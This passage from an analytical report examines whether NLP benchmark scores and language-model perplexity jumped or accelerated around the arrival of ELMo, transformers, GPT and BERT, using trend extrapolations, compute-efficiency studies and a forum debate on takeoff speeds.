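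Peters and colleagues tested ELMo on the first four benchmarks, so the same team reported scores with and without it. The Winograd and Aristo series were included because both tasks had a reputation for being hard. This biases the list, since a test known to be hard for computers is more likely than a random one to show a jump.

A different choice of benchmarks could make the turn look smaller or larger. Fine-grained film-review sentiment would add another series with little change, because ELMo improved the record there by only one point. SWAG, a 2018 test in which the system picks the likeliest continuation of a sentence, would add one with large gains. A system with ordinary word embeddings scored 52.7 on it, the same system with ELMo 59.2, GPT 78.0 and BERT 86.3. But SWAG appeared in the same year as GPT and BERT, so there is no earlier trend to compare these scores with.

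The lead times below come from applying the formula used for GLUE to published scores. The teams that published the scores did not calculate these lead times.

### Gains as a share of errors

Gains are easier to compare across tests as a share of the errors that remained:

errors removed = (new score − old score) ÷ (100 − old score).

Raising a score from 50 to 60 out of 100 removes 20% of the errors, and so does raising it from 90 to 92. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) found that in labelling types of entity, ELMo's context-dependent vectors scored only 3.5 points higher than its context-free ones, but this gain removed 44% of the errors.

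The next table uses the scores that Peters and colleagues published for ELMo. It compares a system that uses ELMo with the same system without it and with the best earlier single system.

| Test | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Errors removed | Previous record | Errors removed from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 25% | 84.4 | 9% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 21% | 91.9 | 4% |
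| Who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17% | 81.7 | 16% |
| OntoNotes coreference | 67.2 | 70.4 | 10% | 67.2 | 10% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 51.4 | 54.7 | 7% | 53.7 | 2% |
| SNLI | 88.0 | 88.7 | 6% | 88.6 | 1% |

The ELMo paper gives the larger set of percentages, which measure what ELMo adds to a given system. The last column matters for the trend in best scores because it measures the gain over the previous record, and those gains are much smaller. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), an introduction to the subject, also compares ELMo with the previous record and gives the same 9%, 4%, 16% and 10% for the four tests it covers. The two measures differ so much on CoNLL-2003 because the previous record already used embeddings from a pretrained language model.

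BERT is compared here with the best competing system that did not use it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the SQuAD and CoNLL-2003 scores, and other teams measured BERT on SNLI and coreference in 2019.

| Test | Best rival | BERT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 23% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 18% |
| OntoNotes coreference | 73.0 | 76.9 | 14% |
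| SNLI | 89.9 | 91.0 | 11% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 93.1 | 92.8 | none |

The size of BERT's gain here also depends on which system it is compared with. The 91.7 on SQuAD 1.1 came from a Microsoft leaderboard entry that had no up-to-date public description. The best system with a published description scored 88.5, and BERT removed 41% of that system's errors. Someone reading research papers in 2018 would have seen a much bigger jump than someone following the leaderboard.

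### Names and coreference: slow climbs that sped up

Systems had been recognising names well for years before the turn.

| Date | CoNLL-2003 F1 | System |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 88.8 | winner of the original contest |
| 2009 | 90.9 | added phrase clusters learned from unlabelled web text |
| November 2015 | 91.6 | neural network with word embeddings |
| May 2017 | 91.9 | added embeddings from a pretrained language model |
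| February 2018 | 92.2 | ELMo |
| August 2018 | 93.1 | embeddings from a language model that works letter by letter |
| October 2018 | 92.8 | BERT |

From 2003 to late 2015 the record rose by about 0.23 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached ELMo's score less than half a year later. ELMo's 0.3-point lead over the previous record was also small given the random variation in scores. Training the same system repeatedly from different random starting points gave scores that typically differed by 0.1 for ELMo and 0.2 for the system it beat.

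The August 2018 result was nearly four years ahead of the old trend, but that trend was so slow that the lead amounts to less than a point. BERT did not set a record. Devlin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning BERT for this task made little difference. The model scored 96.1 on the development set when used as a frozen source of contextual embeddings and 96.4 when fine-tuned. Its context-free word vectors alone scored 91.0. On this test, the advance came from contextual embeddings, which several teams were developing before BERT.

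Coreference was further from solved. In this task, a system has to work out that phrases such as "the actor", "Reeve" and "he" refer to the same person across a whole document.

| Date | OntoNotes average F1 | System |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60.7 | contest winner, rescored with a corrected program |
| September 2016 | 65.7 | neural network that ranks earlier mentions |
| July 2017 | 67.2 | neural network trained on the whole task at once |
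| February 2018 | 70.4 | the same network with ELMo |
| April 2018 | 73.0 | ELMo and an improved network |
| July 2019 | 79.6 | SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that hides runs of neighbouring words |

At the old rate of 1.3 points a year, the record would have reached ELMo's score 1.9 years later than it did, the April 2018 system's score 3.7 years later and SpanBERT's 7.5 years later. The record rose by 12.4 points in the two years to July 2019, nearly five times the earlier pace. Because the lead over the old trend kept growing, this looks more like a change of slope than a single jump.

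The size of the ELMo step depends on the baseline. An ensemble of several copies of the 2017 network had already scored 68.8. Against that baseline, with the earlier rate of improvement recalculated to match, a single system with ELMo was only about five months ahead of the trend.

### SNLI and SQuAD: fast from the start

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* because a lack of large labelled datasets was holding back research on inference. The dataset contained hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, and neural networks that needed many examples improved on it almost immediately. The Stanford NLP Group's web page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, collects published results.

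| Date | SNLI accuracy | System |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 78.2 | classifier using words and word pairs |
| September 2015 | 83.5 | LSTM with attention |
| December 2015 | 86.1 | LSTM that matches the two sentences word by word |
| June 2016 | 86.8 | attention with no recurrent network |
| mid-2017 | 88.6 | LSTMs combined with sentence structure |
| February 2018 | 88.7 | ELMo |
| June 2018 | 89.9 | GPT |
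| October 2018 | 91.0 | BERT |

Most of the rise came in the first four months. From December 2015 to mid-2017, scores rose about 1.7 points a year. At that rate, the score in October 2018 would have been roughly 90.8, and BERT scored 91.0. ELMo reached its score half a year later than the trend predicted. An ensemble of five ELMo systems scored 89.3, only 0.4 points above the best earlier ensemble.

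In mid-2017 the record was almost equal to the 89% rate at which individual annotators agreed with the majority label, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected scores to flatten. With GPT and BERT, scores kept rising at the old pace past that rate. The trend doesn't show whether scores above the annotators' agreement rate reflect better understanding.

Scores on SQuAD rose even faster. In *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 51.0 for a logistic regression model and estimated human performance at 86.8.

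| Date | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | System |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 51.0 | logistic regression |
| November 2016 | 81.1 | several attention-based networks combined |
| November 2017 | 87.4 | eleven models with ELMo combined |
| by October 2018 | 91.7 | Microsoft's combined system, without BERT |
| October 2018 | 93.2 | several BERT models combined |

The record rose by 30 points in the first five months and by 6.3 in the following year. Extending that year's trend from November 2017 gives a prediction of 93.1 for October 2018, 0.1 points below BERT's score. On a log-odds scale, which accounts for the maximum possible score, BERT was about six months ahead of the trend.

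The line ends with a system that used ELMo, but most of the rise came earlier. By the time the ELMo paper came out, the best single system without ELMo had already reached 84.4, more than 33 points above the starting score from a year and a half before.

Other systems had also passed the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1 before BERT. The original estimate of human performance was 86.8, and Stanford's leaderboard later gave 91.2. The combined ELMo models passed the first figure a year before BERT, and Microsoft's system had already passed the second.

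In June 2018, Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer. A strong system that scored 86 on version 1.1 scored 66 on the new one. By 10 December, the best entry without BERT had reached 78.0, and BERT had reached 83.1. BERT's five-point lead was larger than its 1.5-point lead on version 1.1, but systems without BERT had gained 12 points in half a year, a pace of five points every two to three months.

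The human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 is 89.5. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, models passed it within about a year of the test's release, but took more than 15 years to pass the human baseline on older benchmarks such as the Switchboard speech test. The top score on Stanford University's leaderboard was 93.2 in June 2021. Like GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 was released too late to show whether progress had sped up.

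### The Winograd Schema Challenge: flat, then a leap

The Winograd schemas are modeled on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators. After Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, his colleague Ernest Davis wrote 89 of them in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour.

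Writing the sentence pairs was much harder than expected. Both versions have to sound natural, and word associations must not give away the answer. Davis abandoned "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because people talk about foolish mistakes far more often than foolish books. The standard collection stayed small, and most papers use its first 273 sentences, known as WSC273.

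Some colleagues doubted from the start that passing the test required common sense. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that it would attract clever brute-force techniques aimed at one narrow puzzle. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably crack it. Kocijan and colleagues report that their first author later did so as a graduate student.

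#### Years near chance

At the first and only contest, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books. The best got 58% right, and the others did no better than chance. The winning approach scored 52.8% on WSC273, where guessing would score 50%.

Most early systems extracted facts from the sentence, looked up background knowledge and reasoned with rules. In one experiment, a reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and the knowledge by hand, but fewer than 50% when software prepared the sentences. In 2018 a rule-based system that searched the web for knowledge reached 57.1%, which Kocijan and colleagues describe as the first better-than-chance result on the whole set.

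#### Language models from 2018

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, dropped the rules and knowledge bases. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and used a language model to score which version was more probable. For the trophy puzzle, the model compares "because the trophy is too large" with "because the suitcase is too large". Their group of LSTM language models, trained on unlabelled text, scored 63.7%.

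| Date | System | WSC273 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | neural network trained on cause-and-effect pairs | 52.8 |
| 2018 | rules and web searches | 57.1 |
| June 2018 | LSTM language models | 63.7 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra pronoun puzzles | 72.5 |
| later in 2019 | BERT with extra puzzles and a knowledge base | 75.5 |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa with a large set of new puzzles | 90.1 |
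| May 2020 | GPT-3, from a prompt | 88.3 |

People scored 92.1% in a test on about half of the set, so systems had nearly matched them by the end of 2019. If systems had improved steadily from 50% in 2011 to 57.1% in mid-2018, they gained about one point a year, which puts RoBERTa about 30 years ahead of that trend.

That figure is very uncertain. With only 273 questions, a system whose true accuracy is anywhere from 51% to 63% could plausibly score 57.1%. Across that range, the lead varies from 13 years to more than two centuries. Even 13 years exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which no other series here passes.

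The leap had several steps with different causes. Results from two teams make it possible to separate some of them:

| Model and extra training | WSC273 accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, none | 61.9 |
| BERT, about 1,300 easier pronoun puzzles | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, a similar set of easier puzzles | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, about 40,000 puzzles from WinoGrande | 90.1 |

The BERT scores come from Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The RoBERTa scores come from *WinoGrande* (2019), which used new puzzles written by paid crowd workers. Training BERT on similar labelled puzzles added 9.5 points. Switching to RoBERTa added almost 12, although the two teams set up the task differently and the RoBERTa team also had more of the easier puzzles. Training on the larger set added a further seven. Pretraining made the jump possible, but without training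 on labelled puzzles, BERT scored barely higher than the best rule-based system.

#### How GLUE's version got unstuck

WNLI is GLUE's entailment version of the Winograd schema puzzles. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%, and no model beat that until thirteen months after GLUE's release. Devlin and colleagues left the "problematic WNLI set" out of their average GLUE score.

Kocijan, Creţu and their co-authors made a breakthrough in May 2019. They first turned each item back into a pronoun puzzle, then hid the pronoun and had BERT, which was pretrained to predict hidden words, compare the probabilities of the candidate nouns. On its own, this barely raised the score, to 65.8%.

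The gain came from extra training examples. The team searched Wikipedia for sentences that use the same noun twice and hid the second occurrence. Other nouns in the sentence served as wrong answers. This produced about 130 million puzzles without any human labelling, of which they used 2.4 million. In a sample of 200, they judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy, 8.5% impossible and 1% garbled. If c₁ is the right noun, c₂ the wrong one and s the sentence, training minimised

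L = −ln P(c₁ | s) + α × max(0, ln P(c₂ | s) − ln P(c₁ | s) + β),

with α = 20 and β = 0.2. The second part is a penalty that applies unless the right noun is clearly more probable than the wrong one. Suppose the model gives "trophy" a probability of 0.3 and "suitcase" 0.2. If "trophy" is right, there is no penalty and the loss is 1.2. If "suitcase" is right, the loss is 13.7.

Training on the Wikipedia puzzles raised the WNLI score to 71.2%, and adding the smaller set of human-written puzzles raised it to 74.7%, or 14 more correct answers out of 146 than the old ceiling. Microsoft reached 89.0% in June, and by early July this kind of data augmentation had led to the 90.4% that Wang and colleagues recorded, against about 96% for people. WNLI scores went from no progress to nearly human in about two months, at least seven months after BERT came out.

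The long standstill was partly due to how researchers set up the task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, studied the same effect on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, where the best score rose from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa appeared. SuperGLUE's own baseline has the model judge whether the pronoun refers to one given noun, while the RoBERTa team had the model choose among all the nouns in the sentence.

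Liu and Huang's team trained RoBERTa 60 times under each of six set-ups and combined the five best models from each. The combined models scored between 67% and 86% on the test set, with 80% for SuperGLUE's original set-up and 86% for the RoBERTa team's. About six of the 25 points therefore came from the set-up, and most of the rest from a better model and careful tuning. Single runs varied far more, from chance level to near the record, so a team that tried a good model only once or twice could easily have concluded that the task was too hard.

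#### What the 90% consists of

*Back to Square One* (2021) retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and scored it by pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model solved both versions. Accuracy on the Winograd set fell from 89.71% (28 wrong answers among 272 sentences) to 79.41% (28 failed pairs out of 136). Each failed pair therefore contained exactly one mistake, so in about a fifth of the pairs the model chose the same noun both times even though the decisive word had changed.

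Scores on the successor test, WinoGrande, also rose quickly. The best system scored 79.1% in 2019 and 91.3% by 2021, close to the human score of 94%. Researchers were still revising the test years later, and *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrases its sentences.

### Aristo: from 60% to 90% on school science

Aristo is a question-answering system that the Allen Institute for AI began building in 2014. Its main test is the multiple-choice part of New York's Regents science exams, which officials write for schoolchildren. A typical question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts (they move more rapidly). Unlike the other five tests, this one comes from outside AI research.

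The first version of Aristo scored well below 50% even on 4th-grade exams. In 2016 the best system by any team scored 59.3% on an 8th-grade exam. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) then reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo scored 91.6% on 8th-grade questions and more than 83% on 12th-grade ones.

That is an average of about nine points a year for three and a half years, but two scores cannot show whether the pace was steady. They also come from different sets of questions. The strongest evidence for a late acceleration is inside the system. Aristo combines eight programs, called solvers:

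- Some search a large collection of text for sentences that match the question and an answer, or measure how often their words occur together.
- Others reason over simple facts extracted from text, or test whether retrieved sentences entail an answer.
- Two are versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on general reading-comprehension exams and then on science questions. They process retrieved background sentences along with each question.

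The BERT and RoBERTa solvers dominated Aristo's overall score in 2019, and newer solvers generally beat older ones. When the team reported the result, BERT was less than a year old and RoBERTa only weeks old, so at least part of the rise came in a burst at the end. Whether this was a jump or a speed-up of progress already under way depends on how much the older solvers had gained between 2016 and 2018, which the average rate doesn't show.

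The 8th-grade test set had only 119 questions, so 91.6% means 109 correct answers. Clark and colleagues checked the result on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not existed when the project began, and Aristo averaged 93.3%. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the 8th-grade exam.

Aristo's performance was uneven. Without further training, it scored 94% on made-up questions containing "not" but 6% on simple counting questions, worse than random guessing.

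### The verdicts

| Test | Rate before the turn | Record gain with ELMo | Record gain with BERT | Lead over the old trend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.2 points a year | 0.3 | none | nearly 4 years by August 2018, but under one point | slow, with a small speed-up before BERT |
| OntoNotes coreference | 1.3 points a year | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.9 years with ELMo, 7.5 by July 2019 | lasting speed-up |
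| SNLI | 1.7 points a year | 0.1 | 1.1 | about a month | smooth |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 6.3 points a year | 1.4 | 1.5 | none to six months | already rising fast |
| SQuAD 2.0 | no results before 2018 | – | 5.1 | two to three months | rising fast from its release |
| Winograd (WSC273) | about 1 point a year | – | 1.8 | at least 13 years by November 2019 | flat, then a leap |
| Aristo, 8th grade | unclear | – | large | can't be calculated | sped up, with an uncertain starting date |

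(For SNLI and coreference, BERT's gain is over the best earlier system, which already used pretraining. For SQuAD 1.1, ELMo's gain is over the best earlier single system. For Winograd, BERT's gain is from GPT-2's 70.7 to 72.5.)

The benchmarks at the two extremes differ in how much labelled data they had. SNLI had 550,000 examples and SQuAD over 100,000, so networks trained from scratch could learn much of the task before pretraining was introduced. The Winograd set had no training examples, and coreference had fewer than 3,000 documents. But the amount of labelled data doesn't explain everything. Adding ELMo to an existing system removed a larger share of its errors on SQuAD than on coreference, even though SQuAD had far more labelled examples.

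The size of a gain also depends on how much room for improvement was left. On CoNLL-2003 the best systems were making about eight errors in a hundred, so even a clearly better method could add only a point or two. Coreference systems still had 33 points to gain in 2017, and Winograd systems had over 40. Measuring gains in years ahead of trend can mislead, because four years of progress on CoNLL-2003 is under a point, while six months on SQuAD 1.1 is two or three.

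The effect of research attention is the hardest to separate from that of better methods. SQuAD had a busy public leaderboard from its first year, while the Winograd contest drew six entrants in 2016 and never ran again. Kocijan and colleagues list one paper from 2018 that applied language models to the Winograd puzzles and eight from 2019. GLUE had included the puzzles in its average score in 2018, which gave every team that wanted a high average a reason to work on them. Better models and many new researchers arrived at the same time, so some of the jump probably reflects work that nobody had bothered to do before.

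## Did progress in predicting text itself speed up?

Progress in next-word prediction may have sped up modestly around 2017, but the scores show no sharp jump. Researchers have tested language models on the same collections of text since at least 2014, and scores improved at a fairly steady pace through 2017 and 2018, when transformers and GPT arrived. This may be partly because the transformer's advantage over older networks, as measured in later experiments, was modest in small training runs and grew with more compute.

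### What perplexity measures

Perplexity, the usual score for next-word prediction, is e raised to the power of the next-word loss. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. The score is therefore roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Here is how changes to the made-up probabilities for Virginia Woolf's sentence affect the score:

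| Change to the five probabilities | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.55 | 34.7 |
| "depends" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 3.41 | 30.2 |
| all five double | 2.85 | 17.3 |
| "depends" falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 4.47 | 87.1 |

If a model doubles the probability it gives to each word that appears, its perplexity halves. Giving almost no probability to even one word that appears can more than double its perplexity, so a good score depends on avoiding large mistakes.

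On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3, fifteen months later, had 20.5, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the correct next word rose from 2.8% to 4.9%.

GLUE's record starts in 2018 because its makers first had to choose tasks and assemble labelled examples. Perplexity needs only text that the model has not trained on, so researchers could use the same collections for years and score older models on them. It also has no firm human baseline at which people would declare the test solved. In 2017 Shen and colleagues estimated human perplexity at about 12 on another collection, the One Billion Word Benchmark, but they extrapolated this figure from other scores and warned that it was unreliable. Perplexity has a floor above 1 because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose.

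Perplexity scores are comparable only on the same text, divided into words or word pieces in the same way. A bigger limitation for the question of a jump is that perplexity measures how well a model does its pretraining task, not how well it does the tasks people then use it for. BERT is not part of this record because it predicts hidden words instead of next words. Much of what changed in 2018 was that researchers began to fine-tune whole language models for other tasks, which could raise every GLUE score without changing perplexity.

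### Half the compute every eight months

A model can reach a lower perplexity because its developers had better methods or because they spent more on training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the first large attempt to separate the two in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected over 400 language models with scores on the Penn Treebank or on either of two sets of Wikipedia articles, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The analysis required each model's perplexity, date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which they had for 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023.

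They started from a formula that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022, which predicts a transformer's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words or word pieces in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to data. Ho's team then extended the formula so that each parameter and each word of training text counts for more every year, at a steady exponential rate, because methods improve.

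Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training words, so gains per parameter and per training word multiply. Suppose better methods make each parameter twice as effective every 24 months and each training word twice as effective every 12 months. A given amount of compute then becomes twice as effective every 1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

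The actual estimate was close to that example, with the compute needed for a given loss halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Computer hardware following Moore's law takes about two years to double. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

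Ho's team extrapolated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to as much as 22,000 times more compute. That estimate is sensitive to small differences in the rate of progress. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 7.5 months, the gain over nine years is about 22,000 times, but if it halves every 8.4 months, the gain is only about 7,400 times. The team also pointed out that their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000 times.

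### Looking for a break

A formula that assumes a constant rate of improvement can't reveal a change of pace, so Ho's team fitted a version that allowed one rate before a chosen date and another after it. They tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the chosen date in every case, but the difference was marked only for 2017 and usually small otherwise. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one.

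The 2017 result is hard to interpret because the data before 2017 are sparse and, when five dates are tested, one may stand out by chance. The date fits the transformer, which Google published in 2017, better than it fits the turn to self-supervised pretraining. GPT and BERT came out in June and October 2018, and dividing the data at the start of 2018 made little difference.

To estimate the transformer's own contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term that multiplies the loss of every transformer by a constant. Their data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The part of the loss that training can remove was about 4.6% lower for transformers. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, the older networks would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to match the transformers (interval 3.3 to 45.7).

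At one halving every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals two years of better methods, with an interval from 14 months to nearly four years. However, the record scores also reflect growth in training compute, which doubled every six months according to an estimate cited by Ho's team. Together the two trends double "effective compute" every 3.5 months, so a 7.2-fold gain equals about ten months of overall progress, and the top of the interval equals about nineteen. All of these leads are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The rates come from the whole period, including the years after the transformer, so the leads are somewhat too short if the earlier trend was slower.

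### Larger models or better methods?

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models into a part due to scale (more parameters and more text) and a part due to better methods. The split depends on which change is counted first. Suppose an old model has a loss of 5.0. Scaling it up would bring the loss to 4.2, new methods alone would bring it to 4.6, and both together would bring it to 4.0. Scale is worth 0.8 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, an average of 0.7. Methods are worth 0.4 or 0.2, an average of 0.3. The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, and by this measure scale accounts for 70% of the improvement in this example.

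| From | To | Credit to scale | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

Across all their comparisons, scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement. These figures suggest that next-word prediction improved between 2018 and 2020 mainly because OpenAI and others trained much larger models on much more text. Ho's team also show that training compute rose sharply around 2018 and 2019, then returned to its earlier growth rate. If perplexity fell faster in those years, higher spending is a likely cause.

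The table provides little information about the transformer because the formula behind it assumes that methods improve at a steady yearly rate. A sudden gain from a new architecture would look the same as two ordinary years of small improvements. Researchers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress in methods by about a factor of ten.

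### A step that grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same kind of web text and compared how much compute each architecture needed to reach the same loss. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and they tuned the learning rate for each size.

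The answer changed with the loss they chose.

| Where they compared the two | Extra compute the LSTM needed |
|---|---|
| loss of 5.3 (perplexity about 200) | 7.9 times |
| loss of 4.4 (perplexity about 81) | 29 times |
| compute typical of notable models in 2017 | about 77 times |
| compute typical of notable models in 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

(The last row uses the recipe of 2020 for dividing compute between parameters and text.)

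The gap widens because the transformer makes better use of each increase in compute. Gundlach's team assumed that 1.9 of the loss is impossible to remove and fitted a power law to the rest:

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−s),

where C is compute. For the transformer they found an exponent s of 0.093, which means that doubling the compute removes about 6% of the removable loss. The first two rows of the table imply that the same doubling removes only about 4.5% for the LSTM. Every doubling therefore leaves the LSTM further behind.

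By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that newer activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers each saved less than a factor of two in compute. A transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, but from a slightly worse starting point. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

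Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach's team accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from a 2022 correction to the recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text. The total is smaller than Ho's 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but the comparison is loose because Gundlach's team date the 22,000 from 2012, while Ho's team count from 2014.

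Gundlach's team also compare their 77 with a gain of 60 that they credit, apparently by mistake, to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2 and mention 61 only as an older result by Hernandez and Brown for English-to-French translation.

The largest transformer in the experiments had a quarter as many parameters as the first GPT, so the 2023 figure depends on extending the fitted curves a very long way. There is little research on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. In earlier work, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that architecture made little difference to the exponent, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech. When Gundlach's team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

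If the main result is right, the transformer would show up in the record of best perplexity scores as a change of slope rather than a single jump, because its advantage grew with compute budgets. A small laboratory that switched in 2017 might have cut the compute it needed by a factor of eight, and a large one by much more. Ho's steady rate would then combine some real invention with the growing advantage of one old invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post that relies on Gundlach's experiments, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. If nobody had improved any method after 2018, but models had grown until the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large, Ho's approach would record a tenfold improvement in methods.

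Even the larger estimate, a 77-fold gain, is a modest lead over the trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, growth in compute alone would have matched the gain in about three years. If the trend also includes better methods, the lead shrinks to about two years.

### The argument over smooth loss and abrupt abilities

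In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, debated in writing whether AI would progress gradually, as Christiano expects, or in sudden leaps, as Yudkowsky expects. Commenters used the perplexity record as a test case. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of scores on the Penn Treebank and argued that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but not shockingly so, because ordinary progress would have produced the same score in one or two more years.

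Another comment made a similar point about the transformer. Penn Treebank scores had improved smoothly since at least 2014 and continued to improve at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018. The commenter said progress might have been faster after 2017, but their data began only around 2013.

In a later forum discussion, one participant compared a line through the best LSTMs up to 2016 with the scores that followed and found that the slope changed by less than a factor of two. They thought even that change might come from a switch in measurement method partway along the graph. Their explanation was that transformers could use the rapidly growing compute that people had just begun to spend, which is close to what Gundlach's team later found. A participant in a similar exchange objected that the smoothness was partly lucky timing, since more compute would have been available if the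 transformer had arrived later. The extrapolation in Gundlach's paper supports this, with a gain of 77 times in 2017 and 352 times in 2023.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, rejected Barnett's whole approach. Gwern replied that GPT-3 mattered because of what it could do, and that its perplexity on the Penn Treebank had nothing to do with that.

The individual steps in a smooth trend can still be important. "Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids," Gwern wrote, meaning S-shaped curves that start slowly, steepen and then flatten. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with the technology industry's profits, which grew first from personal computers, then from smartphones and online shopping, and then from newer products. The total may rise steadily, but only because people keep inventing new products. On this view, the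 transformer was essential to a trend that would otherwise have flattened, even if no bend is visible where it arrived.

This is a fair warning against inferring that the transformer didn't matter. But it doesn't contradict Barnett's claim, which was only that someone extrapolating the graph in 2018 would have predicted roughly the right perplexity. It also doesn't explain why each new S-curve came soon enough to continue the trend. Gundlach's results suggest that this was partly because growing compute made an existing invention more valuable each year during this period.

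Gwern also argues that nobody could tell from perplexity which abilities would appear, or when. The numbers alone give no reason to expect that a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character (the same loss in another unit) will be useful when a model at 0.90 is largely useless. A reader in 2018 could not have learned from the graph when models would solve Winograd schemas, learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, or write working programs. In *scaling hypothesis*, Gwern lists what GPT-3 could do after being trained only to predict the next word, including arithmetic, translation, unscrambling anagrams and answering SAT analogy questions, and argues that benchmarks missed much of this range.

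Barnett agreed that he could not name anyone who had predicted GPT-2's or GPT-3's abilities, but he considered that a much more specific question than whether models would reach a given score. Tamay Besiroglu, later one of the lead authors with Ho, asked why Gwern dismissed straight lines plotted against time but accepted them against compute. Another reply said that the lack of predictions counted against gradualists only if they had made predictions that failed.

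A commenter named Vaniver argued that a company could sell access to GPT-3 but not to GPT-2, so a graph of revenue from such models would have stayed at zero and then risen. Vaniver added that perplexity was related to this change but would not have shown when it would happen. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that revenue would probably grow smoothly after that.

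### Do task scores follow perplexity?

Several participants thought the connection between perplexity and abilities was more regular than Gwern allowed. One said they would be surprised to find many tasks, including Winograd puzzles, on which scores jumped while perplexity fell smoothly. They gave the example of Google's chatbot Meena. People rated the replies of versions with lower perplexity as more sensible and specific, and the relationship was almost linear.

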